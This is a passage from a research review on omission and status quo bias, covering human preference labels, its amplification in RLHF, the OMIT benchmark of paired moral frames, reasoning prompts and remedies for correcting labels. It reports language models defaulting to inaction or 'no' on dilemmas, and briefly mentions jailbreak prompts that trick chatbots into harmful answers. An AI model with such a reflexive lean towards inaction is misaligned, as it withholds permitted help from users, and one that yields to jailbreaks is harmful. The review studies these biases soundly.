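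The amplification argument still partly holds despite this objection. The invoice calculation starts with a small lean in people and ends with a large one in the system, so it predicts that models will be more biased than their labellers. Centaur's results cannot test that prediction, because its developers trained it to predict what people would choose, not to maximise a reward. That is closer to the case of β = 1, where the system only reproduces proportions. But if the labellers had no measurable lean, like the people in the third study, amplification would produce none in the model.

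These models also probably did not learn much from labels about acting and not acting, since most labels for chat models compare two written replies. The fourth study therefore provides evidence about chat training but very little about hypothetical judgments of what an assistant should do.

Training to avoid harm is a plausible alternative explanation. Developers who want a harmless assistant reward it for declining dangerous requests, which means both saying "no" and doing nothing. Several tests have found that models are strongly averse to causing harm. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that most of 15 models favoured helping everyone equally and rejected harming some people to benefit others, more so than members of the public. In *Do No Harm*, the answers of Llama 3.1 and 3.3 changed dramatically when dilemmas about harming one person to save many were reworded as letting many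 perish to avoid harming one. The two wordings describe the same options, so a model that simply preferred inaction would have had no reason to change its answer.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had already answered. Both models avoided direct harm but also often judged inaction to be immoral. This fits an aversion to harm better than a general preference for inaction.

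But harm avoidance explains only some of what Cheung and colleagues found. It predicts inaction when acting would break a moral rule, but the models also leaned towards inaction when acting broke none. Perhaps the models learned a broader habit of caution from training on refusals, or labellers preferred advice that did not urge a user to make a drastic change. Both explanations are guesses, but either would produce a lean towards inaction without anyone having judged an AI system's action in a hypothetical scenario.

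Pretraining is the remaining possible source. Dentella and colleagues argue that the way people write already reflects human biases, so a model would absorb them from ordinary text. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested this by taking models with different pretraining and training each on the other's instruction dataset, a collection of requests with good answers. Models with the same pretraining still had similar cognitive biases, and the instruction data made little difference.

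This appears to contradict the Llama comparison, but both may be right. The exchange covered a range of cognitive biases and used instruction data that taught by example. According to the calculation, the amplification happens during training against a reward model, which the exchange did not include. An older paper, *Instructed to Bias* (2023), left open whether biases begin in pretraining, grow during later training, or both, and the evidence still doesn't settle this for the preference for inaction.

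### The OMIT benchmark

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published a much larger set of paired frames. They had GPT-5 rewrite 680 difficult moral scenarios from an existing collection as pairs, like the injured deer example, in which a friend either waits for an instruction or is about to act. The second version in each pair describes an action that has been prepared but not completed, such as a bank transfer due the next morning. The pairs exclude actions set in motion by anyone with authority over the decision-maker, because a model might decline to stop those out of deference.

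To find scenarios likely to reveal the bias, the researchers told a model to answer each pair as five philosophers would. One considered only total well-being, another applied Kantian rules, and the other three focused on virtue, care and justifiability to everyone affected. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one philosopher consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite, which left 218 of the 657 usable pairs.

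Eight models answered these pairs in the main test and five more in an appendix. In the main test, the share of pairs on which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% to 55%. The table shows nine of the thirteen models. The last column subtracts the share of pairs on which the model chose action both times, to allow for random answers.

| Model | Inaction twice | Action twice | Difference, in points |
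|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | +54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | +44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | +43 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | +23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | +17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | +6 |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | −3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | −3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | −16 |

On this measure, Gemini 2.0 Flash is biased towards action, and GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 have almost no bias either way. In all three families that Lee and colleagues could compare, the larger model chose inaction half as often. They don't claim that this is a general rule, because models in a family differ in their training as well as their size.

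The rates are higher than a user would see in ordinary moral questions, because the researchers chose the scenarios to expose the bias. Across the eight main models, the average share of double inaction was 30% on the chosen pairs, 17% on a random sample of all pairs, and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. For the five models in the appendix, the average fell from 17% on the chosen pairs to 7.5% on the random sample. Several of the models, including the two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4o mini, were about two years old when the paper came out.

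Cheung and colleagues found a strong preference for inaction in models including GPT-4o, but GPT-4o shows none in OMIT. The two studies use different scenarios and word their questions differently. A preference that appears in only one set of dilemmas is unlikely to be a single stable trait that training instilled. OMIT also includes no human participants, so it cannot show whether any of these models is more biased than people.

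Its questions also always make "no" the inactive answer, so they don't separate a model's preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with questions, as people do in surveys, and found that they tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing a neutral choice between A and B with a choice between "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

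### What happens when the model reasons first

Lee and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompt. Each model answered the 218 pairs again under each one.

| Instruction to the model | Inaction twice | Action twice | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
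| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

When the eight models reason step by step, their average lean towards inaction disappears, because the two kinds of inconsistent pair, double inaction and double action, become equally common. Some of the change comes from answers shifting from one bias to the other. Of the 517 cases of double inaction that the researchers could follow, 52% became consistent, 34% stayed the same, and 14% turned into double action. Gemma 3 12B's double inaction fell from 55% to 10%, but its double action rose from 1% to 23%.

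The two prompts that ask for an answer before the reasoning strengthened the preference for inaction. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model's quick first answer in a hard case tends to be inaction, and that the reasoning then defends it. The prompt that asks a model to imagine the reversed default did worst of the four, even though it applies the reversal idea from human research. Imagining the other version does not replace answering both versions.

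In most of these models, the preference for inaction was strong in one-word answers and much weaker after a paragraph of reasoning. If training had given the models a deep preference for inaction, reasoning about the case should have supported it, just as people defend values they have thought through. The preference looks more like a reflex, which can still matter in an agent that takes thousands of small steps without stopping to reason about each.

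### Newer models and other measurements

The most careful work on newer models concerns the answer format. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put twenty dilemmas, some of them from the work of Cheung and colleagues, to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. Huang asked the questions in many forms, about 1.35 million times in all. Some forms asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether it was opposed. Huang also varied the order of the printed options and, in some forms, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

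The variations separate three biases that a single yes-or-no question mixes together: towards a particular word, towards a position on the page, and towards affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang measures each on a scale from −1 to 1, where either extreme means that the bias alone decides every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning, had a combined bias of −0.91, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna had a bias of only −0.08 on the usual test, but its bias towards affirming was 0.42, which appeared only when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no". Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small biases of every kind.

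In OMIT, the instruction offers "yes" and then "no", and "no" always means inaction. Both of Sonnet 4.5's pulls would therefore raise its count of double inaction, while Luna's pull towards affirming would lower Luna's, so two models with the same view about acting could get opposite scores. Sonnet 4.5's 18% on OMIT is far below what a pull of −0.91 would produce, so the pulls seem to vary between sets of questions. Huang did not test action against inaction, and the results cannot show how much lean towards inaction would remain without this format.

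One of Huang's methods could be used to test whether training passes on a preference for inaction. The models described their decision in their own words, and a second model recorded which option they had chosen. These records typically had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings. Two recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never assigned the same answer to opposite sides. Nobody has yet applied this method to paired frames.

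Researchers have mistaken an effect of question format for a model's preference before. In the Moral Machine crashes, a version of Llama 2 seemed to prefer swerving to staying on course. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced that result with 50,000 crashes and then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Almost all the model's apparent preferences reversed, because under the new labels it chose "(B)" nearly every time it gave a valid answer. Its original preference for swerving was therefore almost no evidence of its values.

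Status quo bias has received less attention than omission bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including this one. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same tests on three models and found that cues meant to trigger bias shifted the answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. These figures pool status quo bias with three others, including the sunk-cost fallacy. Warning the models about such biases made their judgments slightly worse. Ritov and Baron separated attachment to the existing state from reluctance to act in people, but neither paper does so for models.

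No paired-frame results seem to exist for the strongest models released in the autumn of 2026. Among earlier models, larger ones and those that reason before answering lean less towards inaction, which is a reason to expect the newest systems to lean less too. But the newest systems also act for users far more than earlier ones did, and all these tests measure what a model says it would do, not what it does.

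### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies trained a model on labels about acting and not acting. Cheung and colleagues compared models that had already been trained, and Lee and colleagues left the effects of training to later research. The direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one on hypothetical judgments and the other on judgments of behaviour that people had watched.

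Both copies would learn from the same tasks, such as handling a firm's bills in a working replica of its accounts. For the first copy, annotators would choose between written descriptions of the assistant acting and doing nothing. For the second, annotators would watch the assistant do both in the replica and see the results before choosing. The researchers would randomly assign annotators to the two groups, collect the same number of labels from each, include equal numbers of start and stop versions, and use the same reward-model method and β. A third copy, trained only on ordinary comparisons of chat replies, would show how much of any preference for inaction comes from chat training.

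All three copies, and the original model, would then face unfamiliar paired frames. They would answer in their own words, and they would also do the tasks, so that the researchers could count what they did. Several results are possible:

- If the first copy holds back more often than the second, the imagined format is responsible, and training has passed the difference on.
- If the first two copies lean equally, and more than the original model, people's reluctance to act is present in both kinds of judgment.
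- If only the chat copy leans, the search should move to refusals and other parts of chat training.

The researchers could also use the labels to test the amplification formula. They would know the gap in each set of labels and the value of β, so they could calculate in advance how often each copy should act. If the formula holds, a small difference between the two groups of annotators should become a large difference between the two copies, mainly on questions where the annotators were closely divided.

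The experiment would need only about 250 paired scenarios, slightly more than OMIT contains, to tell a 25% rate of double inaction from a 15% rate. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because two models trained on identical labels can differ by chance. With a single pair of models, they could not separate that difference from the effect of the labels.

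## Ways to collect and correct labels on behaviour not yet seen

A developer who needs labels on stopping payments or signing contracts cannot wait for that experiment. Several remedies already exist, but researchers have tried only some of them on moral questions.

| Remedy | What the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Asking each scenario in paired frames | Moral dilemmas, answered by people |
| Rewording the question or training the labeller | Routes through a simple grid game |
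| Telling labellers what the system can do | Clips of a simulated car, and a grid game with computer-generated labels |
| Giving less weight to labels that look biased | Multiple-choice questions with a set right answer, and computer-generated labels |
| Allowing "undecided" answers and repeating questions | Choices between kidney patients |
| Checking hypothetical labels against later, real ones | Little beyond researchers' advice |

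### Separating the outcome from the inaction

In the earlier invoice calculation, labellers valued payment at v = 0.5 and gave inaction a bonus of b = 1, so the share for paying was 38% in the start version. In the stop version, the same bonus counts in favour of paying, so the share is σ(0.5 + 1), or 82%.

The developer sees only the 38% and the 82% but can work back to v and b. Each share converts into log-odds, the logarithm of the share for paying divided by the share against. This undoes σ and gives −0.5 and 1.5. Then

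v = (1.5 + (−0.5)) / 2 = 0.5

b = (1.5 − (−0.5)) / 2 = 1

The bonus lowers one number and raises the other by the same amount, so it cancels out in the average. The developer trains on v and leaves out b. A simpler approach is to collect half the labels from each version and give the reward model only whether the invoice ends up paid. The pooled share for paying is then 60%, compared with the 62% that labellers without the bonus would give.

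With 100 answers to each version, the estimate of v has a margin of error of about 0.3, which is just small enough to show that people favour paying. The method also assumes that everyone leans a little towards inaction. Suppose that 40 people in 100 want the invoice paid, 20 want the money held, and 40 choose inaction every time. The method would then put support for paying at 62%, but it is 67% among the people who care about the outcome. Asking the same people both versions would identify those who always choose inaction, but DeScioli and colleagues found that a person's first answer can change the second, so the two versions are best asked in separate sessions.

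Psychologists have a fuller version of this design, built around the model that Baron and Goodwin examined. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews the studies that used it. Each dilemma has four variants. In two variants of one dilemma, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving an infected student a drug that will kill her. In the other two, the student will die unless the director lets her leave quarantine to go home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one variant and causes only stomach cramps in the other. Giving the drug breaks a moral rule, while sending her home follows one. Giving the drug has better consequences than inaction only when the virus is deadly, and sending her home does only when it is mild. Someone who chooses inaction all four times is responding to neither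 rules nor consequences.

The method measures groups better than individuals. When Americans took the test twice, a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.81 for sensitivity to consequences and 0.84 for sensitivity to rules, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for inaction was only 0.41, partly because the answers that measure it agree poorly with one another even in one sitting. One person's inaction score is therefore too unreliable to use for correcting that person's labels.

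A developer also can't assume that a group leans towards inaction. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* used the same model on people with and without the addiction. Their pooled inaction score was 0.451, significantly below the neutral 0.5, so they leaned slightly towards acting. Correcting their labels for a standard bias towards inaction would have made the labels worse.

The arithmetic also fails if people's values distinguish acting from allowing, because it treats "paid" as one outcome, however it comes about. For someone who holds Foot's view, sending money to a fraudster is worse than failing to stop the transfer. Part of b is then a moral judgment, and averaging removes it along with the mere reluctance. Four variants do not solve this, because a person who thinks the rule against killing is much stricter than the duty to rescue may choose inaction every time, and the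 model will record a general preference for inaction.

A developer could partly solve this by measuring b in scenarios where nobody can be harmed, such as choices about how an assistant should sort documents. If b is 0.3 there, the developer could treat that much as plain reluctance, remove it from the payment labels, and keep the other 0.7 because it may reflect a value people hold. The share for paying would then be 45% in the start version and 77% in the stop version. This assumes that plain reluctance is equally strong in trivial and serious cases, but it may be weaker or stronger in serious ones.

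### Changing the question or training the labeller

People asked a question like "Which do you prefer?" must decide for themselves what to compare. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, illustrates this with a lottery ticket. Winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket is a poor decision either way. Someone who judges results will prefer a clip of a winner to a clip of a loser, while someone who judges decisions may see no difference.

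One experiment tested whether the wording of a question could determine whether people judge immediate outcomes or the quality of decisions. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short routes. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The outcomes question shifted people slightly but significantly towards adding up the points in each route. The decision-making question had no significant effect.

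In a version of the game with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, people were asked a newly worded question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The new wording was meant to make them weigh where the vehicle ended up, but its only significant effect was to move them towards judging the quality of the decisions instead. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

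Training people had a stronger effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants, with practice and feedback, to calculate either the points in a clip or how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Both groups then followed their rule closely in the same game. When other people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged routes in a new spaceship game, only the points training carried over. People who had learned the second, harder rule reported more trouble concentrating. Labels from trained people usually produced better reward models, but in one case a worse one.

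For the invoice, a developer could ask "Which result is better for the firm?" and "What should the assistant do?" as separate questions. The second leaves more room for a preference about inaction, so a large difference between the answers would show that people care how the result comes about. Neither question has had a comparable test on moral scenarios. In the delivery game, the researchers knew the scoring rule and could check who had followed it, but no such rule exists for whether an assistant should expose a colleague's fraud. A developer who trains annotators to ignore the difference between acting and allowing will get consistent labels, but they will reflect the developer's view.

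It also matters whether people know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators changed their answers when they learned they were training a system, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it norms they wanted it to follow. By Colman's argument, those labels may be better because they record how people think a system should behave. But if only some annotators knew the purpose, the dataset would mix two kinds of answer.

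### Telling labellers what the system can do

Someone who says "no" both to starting and to stopping the payment may not trust the assistant to tell real bank details from false ones. That person would rather it left payments alone, which is sensible if the assistant is unreliable.

Suppose a late payment costs the firm $100 and paying a fraudster costs $4,000. Paying an invoice that the assistant judges genuine is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is below 100 in 4,100, or about 2.4%. Two labellers who care equally about the firm's money will disagree if one assumes that 1% of the invoices the assistant judges genuine are fraudulent and the other assumes 5%. The reward model will then learn a difference in values, although the labellers differ only in their estimates of the fraud rate.

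*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A labeller who watches a clip of the car driving safely along the cliff may prefer that road because it is quicker. If the trained car drives less steadily than the one in the clip, that label teaches it to take a road where it may go off the cliff. Preferring the inland road is the better label unless the trained car will drive very well.

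They proposed a version of the usual formula in which people score each step by how well they expect the system to do afterwards. In their simplest setting, they also proved that if the labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, the system can lose up to 10 points from a misjudgement of 1 point, because it may repeat the mistake at every step.

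Dandekar and colleagues then tested the idea on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, using a program as the labeller. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the program's assumed rate of random moves could be right or wrong. The table shows the trained agent's average score at the two extremes they tested.

| | Agent never moves at random | Agent moves at random half the time |
|---|---|---|
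| Labeller assumes no random moves | 7.9 | −8.5 |
| Labeller assumes random moves half the time | 3.5 | −7.4 |

Correct beliefs gave the best score at three of the four rates tested. Underrating the steady agent lowered the score about four times as much as overrating the clumsy one. One small grid cannot show that this holds generally, but the result is a reason to worry about labels from people whose idea of AI assistants is a few years out of date.

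People's beliefs also affect their labels. Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Both groups then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often. A random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the other group about 65% of the time. Neither group of 46 differed significantly from a third group that saw no video, and the analysis kept only answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels may differ.

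Developers cannot show labellers video of behaviour that no system can perform yet. They could instead state an error rate in the question and vary it, asking whether the assistant should pay if it misses one fraud in 20, one in 200 or one in 2,000. Storing the rate with each label would keep the labels usable as the assistant improves. Once clips exist, Dandekar and colleagues advise sampling them representatively, because a developer who hides the failures is manipulating labellers.

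### Correcting for bias in the learning algorithm

The remedies described so far change what people are asked or told. A developer can also leave the labels as they are and change how the reward model learns from them.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on customer feedback, and the hidden context is family income. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content to information about a grant for poorer students, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less.

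When comparisons from people with different preferences are pooled, standard training provably ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This ignores how strong each preference is. Suppose eight students in ten lose 1 point by reading about a grant and the other two gain 10. Showing the information adds 1.2 points per student on average, but it loses 80% of its comparisons.

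If nobody records which version of a paired scenario each label refers to, the version becomes hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each single score with a range of possible scores, and a wide range is a sign that something unrecorded may be dividing the labels. In a dataset that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for avoiding harm, the ranges showed where the two goals conflicted. Scoring replies pessimistically, so that a wide range counted against them, made the reward model much less likely to prefer the harmful answers that "jailbreak" prompts trick a chatbot into giving. However, if people disagree more about actions than about inaction, pessimistic scoring will penalise acting and strengthen the existing lean towards inaction.

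Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to find the biased labels and give them less weight. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the chance D, from 0 to 1, that bias influenced a person's choice. The usual formula then gains a weight w:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(w × (r(A) − r(B))), where w = σ(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ sets where the weight falls, and k sets how sharply. In the larger test, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.3 therefore gets a weight of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so it has almost no effect on the reward model.

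The test used Malberg and colleagues' questions about 29 cognitive biases, with each question reduced to a choice between the least and most biased options. Horter and colleagues generated the labels by computer, with a set number of biased choices for each correct one. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct after standard training | Correct after weighted training |
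|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle row supports the amplification formula. A quarter of the labels were correct, but standard training produced a model that was almost never correct. Giving every label the same lower weight, or a random weight, did not help.

The gains depend on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the trained model's accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with standard training. For the four on which the judge did little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. On a smaller set of questions, weighting labels by whether the question invited bias, ignoring which answer the person had chosen, gave no improvement.

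Omission bias is a serious difficulty for a judge that discards labels it considers biased. Suppose 38 people in 100 choose to start the payment and 62 choose to leave it. If the labellers have the inaction bonus, discarding 39 of the 62 labels restores the true figure of 62% for paying. If the 62 people really think the payment unwise, discarding the same 39 labels reverses a sound majority. The recorded choices are identical in both cases, so a judge that sees only the start version cannot tell them apart. The judge may also share the bias, since many models favoured inaction on OMIT unless they reasoned first.

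Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people said risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where decades of experiments have shown that people choose irrationally. That defence works for their opening example, in which people make the logical error of judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but not for a preference that Foot's followers consider correct.

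### Undecided answers, repeated questions and second thoughts

An annotator who has to answer "yes" or "no" to the invoice question without knowing which is right may say "no" because it seems safer. An "undecided" option would separate these annotators from those who want the assistant to do nothing.

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested the option of flipping a coin on moral choices. Participants answered 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while a second group of 62 could also flip a coin, which they did 30% of the time. The paper checked whether either of two simple ways of handling the second group's answers reproduced the first group's results.

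| Treatment of the coin flips | Share for the more popular patient | Score gap in the Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| People had to choose | 83% | 1.6 |
| Coin flips dropped | 89% | 2.1 |
| Each coin flip counted as half a vote for each patient | 77% | 1.2 |

Neither method worked. If the two groups had similar views, about 70% of the coin-flippers would have chosen the more popular patient when forced to decide, so they had a weak preference but did not want to act on it. Psychologists have suggested several reasons for such indecision, including options that are too alike, strong points on both sides, and reluctance to "play god". A developer would do better to record the reason along with the "undecided" label.

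Undecided answers could also teach an assistant when to ask a person. Ordinary training does not seem to teach this hesitation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models choose the coin flip far less often than people do in dilemmas of the same kind. This was true even of the model that chose it most often, a version of Claude 3.5.

Repeating questions makes it possible to estimate and correct for random slips. If each answer is wrong with probability e, a person will answer a repeated question differently with probability 2e(1 − e). Suppose 56% of labels favour paying and people contradict themselves on 32% of the repeats. Then e is 0.2, and correcting for random slips gives a true share of 60%. This correction cannot remove a lean towards inaction that people share.

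The cost depends on how many questions a developer repeats. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), the small forerunner of the large kidney study, asked people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, which few labelling budgets would allow. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset, and say that nobody knows the smallest number of repeats that would noticeably improve the data. A developer has to measure consistency directly rather than use the cheaper method of screening people in advance, because their results show that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent annotators were.

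Annotators could also revise their answers after thinking them over, as in the reversal test. But reflection can push answers in a particular direction. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports one such effect. Greater sensitivity to norms means more people refusing to pull the lever in a trolley case, and more people sending the student in quarantine home. Philosophers would disagree about whether that is an improvement. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving later answers more weight when people are still working out their views, and using methods that tolerate noise when they waver at random. Keeping both the first and the revised answer lets researchers decide later how to use them.

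### Treating hypothetical labels as a first draft

All these corrections are estimates, which a developer can check once the system starts performing the behaviour. Hypothetical labels would guide the first version of the assistant. People would then judge what it does in limited tests, such as payments under $50 that the firm can recall, and their judgments would gradually replace the hypothetical labels.

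Dandekar and colleagues suggest collecting labels in rounds during training and showing labellers the system's current behaviour before each round. Their experiment did not test this method, since it showed people a single video once.

The developer has to decide how much weight to give the hypothetical labels. Suppose hypothetical approval typically differs from real approval by a proportion s. On a closely divided question, even a very large number of hypothetical labels is then worth only about as much as 0.25/s² real ones, because a random sample of that many real labels would have a similar error. If the typical difference is 18 percentage points, the gap in the mouse experiment, the hypothetical labels are worth only about 8 real ones. They are worth about 50 if it is 7 points, and more than 600 if it is 2 points, the average error in the Swiss survey's estimates.

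Suppose a developer has 1,000 hypothetical labels, 38% of which favour paying, and then collects 200 labels from people who have seen the behaviour, 60% of which do. Pooling all the labels equally gives 42% in favour, so the developer trains the assistant to hold the money. A developer who expects hypothetical labels to be off by 7 points would count the 1,000 as only 50, which gives 56%. The typical error has to be estimated from earlier behaviours that people judged both before and after seeing them, so the first few behaviours will provide little guidance.

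A biased draft can also make it hard to collect the labels needed to correct it. The system trained on biased labels in the earlier calculation paid only 0.7% of the time, so people would have almost no payments to judge. The developer therefore has to make the assistant pay in some randomly chosen test cases, whatever the draft recommends. People should judge each payment before they learn whether the invoice was genuine, since Baron and Ritov found that people judge an action differently depending on how it turned out.

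Nobody can test for some dangers, such as Leike's cooking robot using poisonous ingredients, so a developer will have only the draft labels. If acting would cause the disaster, it may be safer to leave some bias towards inaction in those labels. But the same bias is dangerous when the robot needs to act, for example when it notices that somebody else has poisoned the soup.
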